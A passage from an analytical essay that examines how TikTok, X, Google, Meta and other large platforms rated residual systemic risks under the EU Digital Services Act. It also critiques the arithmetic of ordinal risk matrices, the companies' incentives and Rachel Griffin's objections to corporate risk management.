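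TikTok judged the severity and probability of each risk with its existing measures in place, and did not estimate inherent risk. It used both judgements to assign each risk to a tier that showed its priority for further work.

There is a good case for this shortcut, since Article 34(2) seems to require an assessment of the service as it actually runs. But readers cannot see how much the safeguards contributed to a rating. TikTok argued, for instance, that its For You feed, the stream of recommended videos, helps to limit the spread of harmful content. It said that some legal but risky videos are not eligible for the feed, that moderators review videos that reach a certain number of views, and that extreme content rarely appeals to enough people to spread widely. If TikTok is wrong about any of this, its probability judgements may be too low, but it gave no separate score for the feed or any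 other safeguard that a reader could adjust.

Severity was supposed to range from "very low" to "very high". TikTok described some risks as "moderate" and the risk to fundamental rights as "low to moderate". For all the others, it used the term "material risk", which is not on the scale. The term could mean anything that is not trivial, so a reader cannot tell whether TikTok considered such a risk moderate, high or very high, or reconstruct how it chose the tier.

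TikTok rated probability on a scale from "very unlikely" to "highly likely", but sometimes applied the scale to different kinds of events. In one case it judged it unlikely that content would spread widely, and in another it judged it possible that some content would remain. Some harmful content will almost certainly remain on a service of TikTok's size, and much less of it will spread widely. Two probability ratings may therefore differ because of the wording rather than the risk.

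A tier alone also doesn't show how large a risk is, since a company with only small risks could still put the largest of them in its top tier. X avoided this problem in its 2024 report by tying its new tiers to residual ratings. Critical and high risks are Tier 1, medium risks are Tier 2, and low and negligible risks are Tier 3. TikTok's tiers could show which problem to work on first, but EFF, a digital rights group, noted that the company did not state when it would consider a risk successfully mitigated.

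TikTok explained, for every risk, how the harm could arise on its service and how it could affect users and society. For example, it wrote that election misinformation could erode trust in electoral institutions. Bernard found these short explanations useful for weighing the risks against the safeguards, although they did not make up for the missing scores. By 2025, TikTok was stating at least one residual risk rating in words, "Medium" for fundamental rights.

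### LinkedIn, Pinterest, Wikipedia and Snap

LinkedIn took part of its severity assessment from environmental impact assessments, which predict what a project such as a dam will do to its surroundings. It asked which systems a risk would affect: geographic, political, security, environmental, societal or well-being. Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, notes that LinkedIn was one of the few companies to grapple openly with what makes a risk "systemic", although it stopped short of a definition. (Sullivan heads the industry's Digital Trust and Safety Partnership.)

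LinkedIn's question can identify harm that a count of affected users would miss, such as a loss of trust in an election among people who never saw the false posts. But a list of affected systems does not show how badly each one is harmed. A risk that slightly affects four systems could look worse than one that seriously damages a single system, unless the scoring corrects for this.

LinkedIn and Pinterest also pointed to who uses their services and why. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined what eight social media platforms wrote about the 2024 European elections. LinkedIn and Pinterest repeatedly stressed that people use LinkedIn for work and Pinterest for leisure, not for politics. Both already limited political content and advertising, and their new election measures were less extensive than those of other platforms. In 2025, LinkedIn similarly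 justified its limited measures for minors by saying that it isn't really a service for children.

This is a sensible argument for a low likelihood, but it depends on the audience staying the same, and the harm is no less severe when it occurs.

Tessa and colleagues sorted the eight platforms by how strongly the elections had affected their risk assessments and measures. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were in the highest group, and X was in the middle group with TikTok and Snapchat. X had rated its own residual risk for elections High in 2023. This doesn't contradict the grouping, which is the researchers' own and reflects reach, political advertising and the number of measures, among other things. High inherent risk can lead a company to take many measures, and taking few can leave it with a high residual risk.

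The same researchers also examined 1.58 billion moderation decisions that the eight platforms had reported to an EU database over eight months around the elections. They found no significant change in enforcement patterns. The platforms may have done little differently, or the database's structure may have hidden what they did. Either way, the data give little support to a residual rating that relies on special election measures.

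The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, records its risks and countermeasures in a register that The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, described as a living document. The foundation considers a government block of the whole site the biggest risk to Wikipedia. According to Sullivan, it left this risk out of the DSA assessment because it did not currently see it as a systemic risk in the EU or as clearly linked to Wikipedia's design, functioning or use. That is a fair reading of Article 34, but it means a risk can be excluded before scoring starts, so a set of DSA ratings, however low, may not include the risk that worries an organisation most.

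Snap, the company behind Snapchat, publishes both its results and its methodology. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that Snap devoted seven pages of its assessment to physical and mental well-being but concentrated on risks from content, much as Meta had. The institute also compared Snap and YouTube, using evidence from US lawsuits to examine what the companies measure internally. Both had extensive data on user behaviour and could evaluate their safeguards. However, their EU risk assessments mostly described policies, features and processes and did not report measured outcomes. The companies may therefore have the missing evidence for at least some risks.

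### Adding up the ratings

The residual risks that the platforms rated low, medium or high cannot be fully counted because Google did not publish its ratings. X listed all fifteen of its ratings. Meta published ratings for its problem areas and TikTok published its tiers, but Bernard, who read both companies' reports, does not give totals for either.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because the number and share of low ratings depend on how finely each company divides its risks. Google had 27 statements on fundamental rights, X had six assessments and TikTok had one. If all three considered these risks low, Google would add 27 low ratings per service to the count and TikTok only one, despite reaching the same conclusion.

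The labels have no common meaning either. ECNL reviewed three years of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that no company explained what level of risk it would accept or which metrics and benchmarks it used to judge the severity and likelihood of each risk. The later reports were better organised and easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

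Comparisons over time are difficult too. Bernard noted that in 2025 many of the platforms were still changing their categories, their data or the weight they gave to existing controls. If a rating falls from the previous year, the service may have become safer, or the company may have changed how it calculates the rating. Google would be the easiest to compare across years because its method is stable, but it did not publish the ratings needed.

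The table compares the four methods. The last column covers changes up to the 2025 reports.

| Services | What the company scored | Scale and method | Inherent risk and scores shown? | Residual ratings | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (2024) | 122 risks in 19 problem areas | An inherent and a residual rating for each risk | Inherent and residual ratings by problem area | Published by area; no total in Bernard | Some areas renamed or merged |
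| Google's five services (2023) | 40 risk statements | Severity, weighted above probability, then preparedness | In words, for some risks only | Cannot be counted: no table published | Same method, 42 statements |
| TikTok (2023) | Risks listed in Article 34(1), with illegal content subdivided | Severity from "very low" to "very high", probability from "very unlikely" to "highly likely", then a priority tier | No inherent risk; severity and probability in words, not always from the scale | Published as tiers; no total in Bernard | "Medium" stated for fundamental rights |
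| X (2023) | 15 assessments | Likelihood, severity and controls, each from 1 to 5 | Yes, including the parts of each severity score | 2 High, 8 Medium, 5 Low | Three phases instead of four |

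## Why did most residual risks come out low or moderate?

X rated thirteen of its fifteen residual risks Medium or Low. The other large platforms did not publish enough for a full count, though much of what they disclosed also suggests mostly low or moderate ratings. Effective safeguards are the simplest explanation, and some of the platforms' safeguards clearly do work. But X's scoring rule would have produced mostly Medium and Low ratings for any controls that X considered well documented, whether or not they reduced harm. Companies also had good reasons to avoid publishing a high rating.

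### The arithmetic of X's matrix

In X's residual matrix, "defined" controls lower any risk rated Medium or above by one level. "Managed" controls lower a High or Critical risk by two levels, and "optimised" controls lower it by three. Of the fifteen cells for controls graded "defined" or better, seven are Negligible, five are Low, two are Medium and one is High. The High cell is for a Critical inherent risk with "defined" controls. X graded fourteen of its fifteen sets of controls "defined" or "managed", with elections as the exception.

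X never rated an inherent risk below Medium and never graded controls "optimised", so those fourteen assessments fell within a block of six cells, five of which are Medium or Low. (Child sexual abuse material falls between two of the cells because its control score was 2.5.) None of them could be rated Negligible, because the lowest score in the block is 6 and Negligible ends at 4.

The table shows how X's fifteen inherent ratings would have turned out with other control grades, and with a stricter rule.

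| Control grades | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As X graded them | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| All "ad hoc" | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| All "defined" | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| All "managed" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| As X graded them, with no reduction below "managed" | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

If X had graded every set of controls "defined", its distribution of residual risk ratings would have been almost the same. The individual grades affected which rating each risk received, but had little effect on how many risks were rated Medium or Low.

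The last row keeps all of X's judgements and changes only the rule for how much controls lower a risk. "Managed" controls lower it by one level, "optimised" controls lower it by two, and weaker controls don't lower it. Ten of the fifteen residual risks are then High or Critical, instead of two. This rule is probably too harsh, because inherent risk is supposed to describe a platform with no controls, and a documented, proactive process should lower that risk somewhat. But X did not explain why a "defined" process should lower a risk by exactly one level, and most of its Medium ratings depend on that reduction.

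This explanation applies only to X. TikTok assessed each risk with its safeguards already in place, so it made no such reduction, and Google did not publish the numbers needed to test its ratings in the same way.

### A starting point nobody has observed

A residual risk rating starts from an estimate of inherent risk, meaning the risk before any mitigation. The companies know they can't measure this directly, because no large platform has run for a year without moderation. Bernard quotes Google's first report, in which the company called the estimate of inherent risk "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract". Google (2025) calls it "a theoretical and high-level estimate" and adds that these risks "do not actually manifest" because of the steps it takes.

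Inherent risk is also hard to define. Google (2024) defined it on Search as the risk "absent any action taken by Google". Taken literally, that excludes the ranking of results, without which there is no search engine to assess. The 2025 wording is more sensible because it excludes only Google's efforts to reduce risk. But staff still have to decide whether a ranking system that keeps low-quality pages out of sight is part of the product or a safeguard.

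Suppose a video service samples its traffic and finds 10,000 views of scam videos a day with all its filters running. Staff have to guess how many views there would be without the filters.

| Guess without filters | Measured with filters | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

The number of views is 10,000 in every row. If staff grade the filters by the share of harm they prevent, a higher estimate of the harm that would occur without them raises the grade from mediocre to excellent.

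In X's formula, however, a higher baseline raises the residual score if the control grade stays the same. A High risk with "defined" controls scores 12, which is Medium, while a Critical risk with the same controls scores 15, which is High. The company benefits only if the higher baseline also leads to a better grade for its controls. A Critical risk with "managed" controls scores 10, which is also Medium, but the controls appear to have lowered the risk by two levels instead of one. X's scale also caps inherent risk at Critical, however bad an unmoderated platform would be, and "managed" controls always bring Critical down to Medium.

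The same problem affects claims of improvement. Google reported in 2024 that some inherent risks had risen since 2023, because of election manipulation, generative AI and armed conflict, while residual risk had fallen overall. That may well be true, but the scores can exaggerate how much the safeguards improved. If inherent risk rose from 60 to 80 on an invented scale while residual risk fell from 30 to 28, the safeguards would seem to have gone from removing 50% of the risk to removing 65%. If staff had left inherent risk at 60, the second figure would have been 53%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the higher inherent risk score, which nobody measured.

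Google found in both years that its preparedness was generally highest where inherent risk was greatest, and took this as confirmation that it was putting its resources in the right places. The same correlation would also appear if staff started with a rough idea of how much harm remained on a service and scored preparedness to fit it, because a high inherent risk score would then require a high preparedness score. The correlation therefore can't confirm either explanation.

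A more serious problem is that some "inherent" scores already reflect the controls. X based its likelihood scale partly on what had happened on the service, which was moderated at the time. For example, it estimated that public security incidents occur weekly, using data on what had triggered its own sweeps. X treated the resulting High rating as inherent, then lowered it to Medium because of its controls. If incidents occur weekly even with the controls running, X counted the effect of the controls twice, and High may be closer to the residual risk. Sweeps may limit the damage after an incident without affecting how many incidents there are, but X did not make this distinction in its scores.

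Google's method has a similar weakness. It estimates probability from the prevalence of violating content and the number of successful appeals, both of which come from a moderated service. Some of X's inherent risks exist because of its controls, such as the risk that its content policies pose to freedom of expression. An unmoderated platform would have no wrongful removals, so the inherent level of that risk could be lower than the residual level.

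### Credit for having a process

X says its control scale considers how complete, operational and effective a measure is, and whether there is an established process for improving it. But its published descriptions of "defined" and "managed" controls concern only how well a company documents and runs its processes. Only the description of the top grade, "optimised", mentions effectiveness, and X did not give that grade to any of its controls. Going by the published wording, then, none of the fifteen grades X gave required evidence that a measure had reduced harm.

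The term "operationally effective" in X's top grade may not require it either. Auditors usually call a control operationally effective if it runs as designed. A control that has specialists review every user report of child sexual abuse material can run as designed even if most of the material is never reported.

X rated the residual risk for elections High because it graded its election controls "ad hoc". If it had written down and standardised what its election teams were already doing, it could have regraded the controls as "defined". That would have lowered the score from 16 to 12 and the rating from High to Medium, without changing what voters saw.

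In X's assessment of risks to minors, a known gap did not prevent a low rating. X listed endless scrolling and excessive use among the inherent risks, and the only residual risk it named was its lack of product features to reduce excessive use. It still graded its controls for minors "managed", the best grade it gave to anything, and rated the residual risk Low.

Several of the measures that X counted as controls are also only indirectly related to the harm. For human dignity and non-discrimination, it listed its transparency reports and the publication of its recommendation algorithm. For public health, it cited about a million enforcement actions a day against accounts and posts in the EU under its spam and manipulation policies. That figure could reflect thorough enforcement or a large amount of spam, and it does not measure how much false health information people saw.

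Google's preparedness score, unlike X's published grades, depends partly on how far the measures prevent or address the harm. That is the right thing to assess, but Google does not publish its findings on this for individual risks.

Documentation has some value. A repeatable process is more likely to survive the departure of the person who invented it, and X's "ad hoc" grade for elections did reflect a real weakness. For some harms, such as a loss of trust in elections, nobody has a good way to measure what a safeguard achieves, so the quality of the process may be the best evidence available. Where results can be measured, though, it is a mistake to judge a safeguard by its process instead. Article 35 requires "effective" measures, and Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* accordingly makes the measurability of mitigation one of its four benchmarks for judging the reports.

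### One rating for very different harms

X's assessment of human dignity, non-discrimination and other rights covers media that encourages self-harm, which X says could indirectly endanger a user's right to life. It also covers the risk that enforcing X's rules could limit how people express their language and culture. A single gravity score of 3 out of 5 covers both, and the assessment's final rating was Medium.

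If X had scored self-harm content separately, with the same gravity of 5 it gave public health, and left everything else unchanged, severity would be 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.3, or 4. With a likelihood of 5, the inherent risk would be 20, or Critical, and "defined" controls would reduce it to 15, or High. A gravity of 4 would lead to the same rating, because X would round the severity of 3.5 up to 4. A separate score might differ in other ways too, for instance because fewer people see such content. But readers can learn very little about the most dangerous content in the group from its overall Medium rating.

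X wrote that it had fully assessed each area of potential harm however it was grouped, but it did not explain how it combined the areas into one score. If staff looked for a typical value, the score would tend towards the middle, because severe harms would raise it and mild ones would lower it. Broad categories therefore explain Medium ratings better than Low ones, and they can exaggerate a mild risk as easily as they hide a severe one.

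In 2024, Google assessed potentially illegal content on Search separately from potentially illegal activity. It found lower levels of residual risk for the content, but more elevated levels for activity such as sharing explicit images without consent, which Google often cannot recognise as illegal until the person affected reports it. A single rating for everything illegal might have hidden that difference.

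The choice of categories matters as well as their size. Bernard thought that Meta was in effect "putting its thumb on the scale" in favour of finding that its measures worked, because it translated the law's risks into areas that its own policies already covered. He did not accuse Meta of bad faith, and he noted that the Commission had given little guidance. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Meta also treated physical and mental well-being as a matter that cut across several areas of risk. A harm divided among many categories may not raise the rating of any of them.

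### Reasons to avoid a high rating

Sullivan, whose organisation represents the industry, describes the reports as "written defensively". He says platforms wrote them primarily for European regulators but knew that other governments, litigants and campaigners would eventually study them too. He expects cautious legal departments to publish no more than they must. Bernard similarly notes that platforms that volunteer more detail about risks could face closer regulatory scrutiny, civil liability and bad publicity.

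X's report contains direct evidence of this concern. X states that its results should not be used for any purpose other than the DSA, "including for other regulatory or litigation purposes", and that readers should not consider the scores in isolation.

The incentive can also affect what a company chooses to examine. Shortly before the first reports appeared, Broughton Micova and Enstone (2024) predicted in *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments* that platforms would focus narrowly on the areas they control most, such as enforcing their terms of use and moderating content. Platforms also have the most safeguards to list in these areas, so this focus can produce reassuring ratings even if nobody deliberately lowers a score.

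Responding to the Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok, the law firm Slaughter and May objected in *TikTok's "Addictive Design" Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026) that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA "rely on self-incrimination". A platform must explain why it is dangerous and what it is doing about it, and the Commission then decides whether that is enough. The firm finds this especially awkward because platforms make money from engagement and may have to describe the features that produce it as harmful.

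The firm also complains about uncertainty. The DSA mentions addictive design only in its recitals, and neither the law nor any guidance on Articles 34 and 35 explains when heavy use becomes addiction. The European Board for Digital Services published a report on mitigation practices in 2025 but declined to single out any as "best" or necessarily even "good". After the Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million over its risk assessment, Slaughter and May (2026) repeated the argument and asked how platforms could comply effectively when expectations are so changeable.

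A high residual rating is not by itself an admission of a breach, and makers of medicines also have to report the dangers of their own products, so "self-incrimination" overstates the case. But the complaint about uncertainty is fair and helps explain the ratings. Without a threshold, a company cannot know whether the Commission will take a High rating as honesty or as proof that its measures have failed. A Negligible rating on a service with millions of users would look careless. Medium is probably the safest rating, because it lets a company acknowledge a problem without admitting that it has handled it badly.

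It is hard to say how much this affected the scores. None of the published material shows a platform lowering a rating for legal reasons, and X published two High ratings. Sullivan suggests that the Commission may have found those ratings unacceptable. When the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, its concerns included elections and terrorist content, the two subjects X had rated High. They also included hate speech, which X had rated Medium, so the lower rating did not protect X. The Temu case suggests that a company can also get into trouble by being too optimistic, since the Commission objected that Temu had underestimated how often shoppers were likely to come across illegal products. The platforms did not know about that case when they wrote their first assessments in 2023.

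### The platforms' case

The platforms can cite safeguards with measured effects. In many countries, Google shows a prominent warning to people whose searches clearly relate to child sexual abuse material. In its evaluations, the warning reduced follow-on searches for such material by 15%, and 20% to 27% more searches ended without the user interacting with any result. In 2025, Google reported that ranking changes aimed at fake explicit images had cut exposure to explicit image results by over 70%. X reported 70% less spam in direct messages after it let users limit their inboxes to verified accounts.

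Measurements like these are valuable because they compare the service with and without one safeguard, so nobody has to imagine an unmoderated platform. They also show how much effects vary. On its own, a warning that prevents 15% of follow-on searches leaves 85% of them. But Google also blocks results and removes known images, and in 2023 it reported and removed nearly 850,000 web addresses for such material. Together, these measures seem very likely to lower the risk a great deal. Google says its automated matching of known images does so, but it does not publish a score that would show by how much.

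The platforms also defend the risk that remains. X argues that removing it entirely would often mean restricting users' rights. Google accepts that people who deliberately look for harmful or possibly illegal material on Search will sometimes find it, because broader restrictions would also keep lawful information from people entitled to see it. It considers this outcome appropriate, given the purpose of a search engine and the DSA's concern for freedom of expression.

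If controls stop much of the harm but respect for rights prevents them from stopping the rest, we shouldn't expect residual risk to disappear, and many risks should end up near the middle of the scale.

The argument is weaker as a defence of particular ratings, because a platform that protects free expression by leaving more harmful content online may have to accept a higher rating for that harm. It also applies more to some risks than to others. Restricting political speech to reduce misinformation clearly interferes with users' rights, while giving minors a tool to limit their time on the service interferes much less. X had named the lack of such a tool as a gap when it rated the risk to minors Low.

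## Are the scales arbitrary?

The scales are partly arbitrary. X's scores only put grades in order, so the result of multiplying them can depend on which numbers X chose for the grades. This matters less than critics of risk matrices might expect. More than half of the comparisons between X's inherent risks would come out the same under any sensible numbering, and giving the three parts of its severity score equal weight would change only one final rating. Comparing unlike harms is harder, because no formula can determine whether a wrongly deleted post is worse than a hateful one that stays up, so somebody has to decide.

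### Multiplying grades

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices, many of which come from the scales. Multiplication makes sense on a ratio scale such as weight, where 10 kilos is twice as much as 5, but not on an ordinal scale. Krisper, an engineer at Graz University of Technology, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate". Once a company replaces the words with 4 and 3, multiplying them looks valid, even though the scale is still ordinal.

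X multiplies ordinal scores twice, and its severity formula adds weighted ordinal scores. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late based on a critique by the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, covers two main types of scoring method, one of which is weighted scores.

The direction of the numbering alone can change a ranking. In 2013, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that promoted risk matrices and demonstrated their use. Five gave the worst outcomes the lowest numbers, and the other 25 gave them the highest. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work, reports that this choice can determine whether a risk ranks first or last.

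X's risk ranking also depends on how the grades are numbered. X gave intellectual property a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 2, and public health a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4. The products are 10 and 12, so public health has the larger inherent risk. If X had kept the same judgements but numbered the grades in reverse, with 1 as the worst, intellectual property would score 1 × 4 = 4 and public health 3 × 2 = 6. A lower score would then mean a larger risk, so intellectual property would rank above public health.

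### Range compression and rank reversal

Much of the criticism of risk matrices goes back to Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which examined their mathematics. One fault is *range compression*, where risks of very different sizes get the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* describes a matrix whose top category covers every loss above $20 million. There, a loss of $50 billion, the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil well blowout, falls in the same category as one 2,500 times smaller.

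*Rank reversal* is worse, because the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which makes 6. The plane scores 4 for impact but only 1 for frequency, which makes 4. Yet the car loses 26 litres a year and the plane 200. (Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, a slip that understates the case.)

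*Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) makes the same complaint about scoring methods in general. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's guide to risk scoring, the paper established that multiplying ordinal scores routinely produces reversed rankings and uninformative ratings.

Cox argues that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more frequent harms tend to be milder. In a grid with two rows and two columns, suppose probability and damage each run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The grid rates a risk with a probability of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 as low. Its expected damage (probability times damage) is 0.14. The grid rates a risk with a probability of 0.65 and damage of 0.1 as medium because its probability is high, but its expected damage is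 only 0.065. In both cases, probability and damage add up to 0.75. If that were true of every risk on the list, the grid would get every comparison between a low and a medium risk wrong, and choosing at random would be more accurate.

Eight to Late (2009) notes that negative correlations between likelihood and severity are quite common, because many situations mix frequent minor harms with rare serious ones. Across X's fifteen assessments, the rank correlation is only about −0.2, so Cox's worst case doesn't describe X's matrix well, though the more ordinary faults do apply to it.

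### X's likelihood scale in events per year

Reading the intervals in X's likelihood scale as rates gives a rough number of events per year.

| Likelihood score | Next incident | Events a year | Increase over the grade below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within a year | 1 | – |
| 2 | Within six months | 2 | 2 times |
| 3 | Within a month | 12 | 6 times |
| 4 | Within two weeks | 26 | About 2 times |
| 5 | Every day | 365 or more | At least 14 times |

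Moving from 4 to 5 on the likelihood scale raises the score by a quarter but the frequency at least fourteenfold. Under X's formula, a harm that occurs daily with a severity of 3 scores 15, and one that occurs every two weeks with a severity of 4 scores 16, so the fortnightly harm ranks higher. In terms of total harm over a year, that ranking is right only if each fortnightly event is more than 14 times as bad as each daily one.

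In its report, X scored hate speech 5 for likelihood and 3 for severity, and gender-based violence 4 for both. Sharing someone's intimate images without consent may well do over 14 times as much harm as a single hateful post, but X did not argue this, and a one-point difference in severity does not represent it.

If a severity of 4 meant twice the harm of a severity of 2, daily copyright infringement (severity 2) would add up to 730 units of harm a year (365 × 2), and fortnightly harm to elections (severity 4) would add up to 104 (26 × 4). Copyright infringement on X would then be about seven times as serious as election interference, which is implausible. So the steps in severity must stand for much larger differences in harm, but X did not say how large.

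The top likelihood grade has no upper limit, so a company could cut daily incidents from 100,000 to one without changing its score. Likelihood also doesn't distinguish between the seven assessments that scored 5.

Uneven steps are not a mistake in themselves. Harms on a large platform range from yearly to constant, and a short scale can cover that range only if each step multiplies the frequency. But scores on such a scale behave like logarithms, and the way to multiply two quantities using their logarithms is to add them. Krisper describes a safety method in the car industry, set out in the standard ISO 26262, that does this: engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and add up the ranks. (Krisper still objects, because ordinal scales do not define addition either.)

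Adding likelihood and severity scores can rank risks differently from multiplying them. A monthly harm of moderate severity scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, while a yearly harm of the highest severity scores 1 and 5. Adding gives 6 for both, but multiplying gives 9 for the first and 5 for the second. When two risks have the same sum, multiplying gives a lower score to the one that is extreme on one scale and low on the other. The most important example is a rare catastrophe.

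### The exception for rare crises

X noticed this problem. Its formula scores a crisis of the highest severity 5 (Low) if it may occur within a year and 10 (Medium) if it may occur within six months. X wrote that such crises could pose a higher risk than its framework can show, because their nature and timing are hard to foresee. It therefore raised both cells of the matrix to High but left their numbers unchanged.

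Wolters Kluwer, a vendor of professional software, warns that very rare but catastrophic events tend to "fall off" a badly designed risk grid, and suggests giving the worst severity category top priority whatever the probability. X takes a similar approach but rates such events High instead of Critical.

 

Under the exception, though, a one-point increase in severity can raise a risk by three levels. A harm that may occur within a year scores 4, or Negligible, if its severity is 4, but is rated High if its severity is 5. Because X rounds the weighted severity, an increase from 4.4 to 4.5 is enough to cause this jump, and a single point on remediability, the least important component, changes the weighted severity by exactly 0.1. Krisper explains a test that Cox proposed for this, "betweenness", under which a small change in the inputs should never move a risk directly from the lowest class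 to the highest. X's matrix passes only because it has one more class above High.

X did not use the exception because no assessment had a likelihood below 3. X's categories make a lower score almost impossible, because public security and public health each cover frequent incidents as well as rare crises, and the frequent incidents raise the likelihood score. To apply the exception, X would have had to assess a crisis separately.

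### Controls that make the risk worse

X defined inherent risk as the risk without controls, so adding controls should lower it or, at worst, leave it unchanged. Yet in X's residual matrix, "weak" controls raise every risk level except Critical, which is already the highest.

Under a literal reading of X's matrix, a platform with an incomplete, informal filter is more dangerous than one with no filter. That can be true, because erratic moderation may silence people without stopping much abuse, and a reporting button that nobody monitors may give users false confidence. But X did not make this argument, and its matrix applies the increase to every kind of risk.

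A likelier explanation is that the formula has no setting for "no controls". Multiplying by 4 happens to leave every label unchanged, so "ad hoc" became the neutral grade, and a grade of "weak" can raise the risk label. X did not grade any controls "weak", so this did not affect any published rating.

The error in the grading of controls did not favour X. The obvious correction is to make "weak" the neutral grade and move every other grade's effect up by one. Ad hoc controls would then lower a risk as much as defined ones do now, and defined controls as much as managed ones do now. The score for elections would fall from 16 to 12 and the score for terrorist content from 15 to 10, so both of X's High ratings would become Medium.

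### How much the weights and bands matter

X chose its own weights and bands. Neither the DSA nor the UN Guiding Principles includes percentages. For severity, X relied on the principles and an internal "harm taxonomy", a shared list of types of harm with criteria for judging them.

X published the component scores, so anyone can check how much these choices affected the results. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time.

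| Method | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| As X published it | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Equal weights for scope, scale and remediability | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Highest of the three components, instead of a weighted average | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Residual risk counts as High from 12 instead of 15 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The exact weights have little effect on the labels. With equal weights, only private and family life changes, from Medium to Low. Averaging the components has a larger effect. If the worst component had set the severity, hate speech and private life would have become High, and public health would have become Medium.

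The boundary of the High band matters most. Six assessments have a residual score of exactly 12 and a seventh has 12.5, so starting the band at 12 would make nine of the fifteen ratings High. X did not explain why the band starts at 15. Krisper says that people often choose such thresholds arbitrarily and for simplicity, and X's bands do look simple, since each covers five points except the first and last. JPT reports a similar problem with the input categories, where a small change in the ranges that define them could lead to a large change in priorities.

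A single score can also change a rating. Public health had a weighted severity of 4.4, which X rounded to 4. One more point on remediability would have raised the severity to 4.5, which rounds to 5, and the residual rating from Low to Medium.

### Comparing unlike rights

X gave hate speech and freedom of expression the same gravity score, 3 out of 5, and both ended with a residual score of 12. The equal gravity scores imply that the typical harm from hateful posts is about as grave as the typical harm from restricting lawful ones. Some people would score hate speech far higher and others would score freedom of expression far higher, even if they agreed on every fact about X.

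X's definitions already imply answers to such questions. Its gravity scale puts special emphasis on physical and psychological harm, so it tends to rate threats to individuals above damage to elections. The number of people affected makes up 40% of severity, so a grave harm scores lower if it affects only a small group. Private and family life received the highest gravity score, 5, but its severity before rounding was only 3.6 because X judged that few users were affected. Counting the people affected is a natural way to allocate moderators, but it fits less well with fundamental rights, which are supposed to protect people even when there are few of them.

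Whether private companies should make such choices at all is partly a constitutional question. Palumbo's *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* examines the DSA against the Meroni doctrine, EU case law that limits the delegation of discretionary powers. Under the DSA, companies assess and mitigate risks to public and private interests, and only the Commission supervises how they do it.

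### Rachel Griffin's critique

The engineers' objections assume that a correct ranking exists. Krisper can show that the matrix misjudged the car and the plane because oil can be measured in litres. Many of the DSA's risks have no comparable unit. Griffin (2025), a legal scholar at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* that this is a problem with the whole approach.

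Griffin observes that the DSA is mostly concerned with the continuous, diffuse and often indirect effects of a platform's business, rather than with risks in the classic sense of harmful events that may or may not happen. Experts disagree about how large these effects are and whether some of them exist at all. People also disagree about what the protected values mean. "Civic discourse", for example, is not an established legal term, and the DSA does not define it. Griffin concludes that assessing such effects by probability is "not only value-laden and contestable but on some level arbitrary".

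She does not deny that the harms are real, but she argues that there is no neutral way to define and measure them, so the result depends on who defines them. Judgements about chemicals and pollution also involve political choices, but in those cases people at least broadly agree on what the harm is, such as a higher rate of cancer.

Griffin expects companies to use this freedom in their own interest. The list of possible risks and remedies is almost unlimited, so they can pick those that cost least and disrupt the business least. They can also present existing tools as new protections. For instance, a filter that keeps advertisements away from content unsuitable for families could be described as a child safety measure. Even sincere compliance staff can end up doing this, because they have to work with data and budgets that the company set up for commercial purposes.

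Some risks are never scored. Most large platforms ban sexually explicit content, and each could reasonably decide that the benefits for child safety outweigh the limits on adults' free expression. But each company assesses only its own service, so no report covers what happens when people cannot post such content on any major platform. A company is also unlikely to conclude that its core business, such as advertising based on personal data, is itself the risk.

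Griffin also objects that the language of risk makes political conflicts look technical. A measure that hides disinformation may also suppress independent political news, and she sees no apolitical way to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. The DSA asks companies to consult the groups most affected by "the risks", which implies that the risks are already known.

Her argument is strongest when it concerns comparing unlike rights. Even perfect data on deleted and hateful posts would not show how many deleted posts should count as much as one hateful post. Her argument is weaker for harms that nearly everyone defines the same way, such as the circulation of known child abuse images, where a company can count at least part of the problem. Much of her evidence for corporate influence comes from finance, environmental law and other fields, and she accepts that platforms may work differently.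 X's two High ratings also show that a company with wide discretion does not always give itself the most flattering score.

Griffin is also wary of having public authorities set the scales instead. Platforms carry journalism, protest and everyday political argument, so a government that rates the severity of each kind of speech could use the scale against its critics. She adds that governments and platforms may both prefer to treat risk as a matter of finding and removing bad posts, which requires only modest changes to existing moderation systems and leaves the platform's design alone.

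### The case for a rough scale

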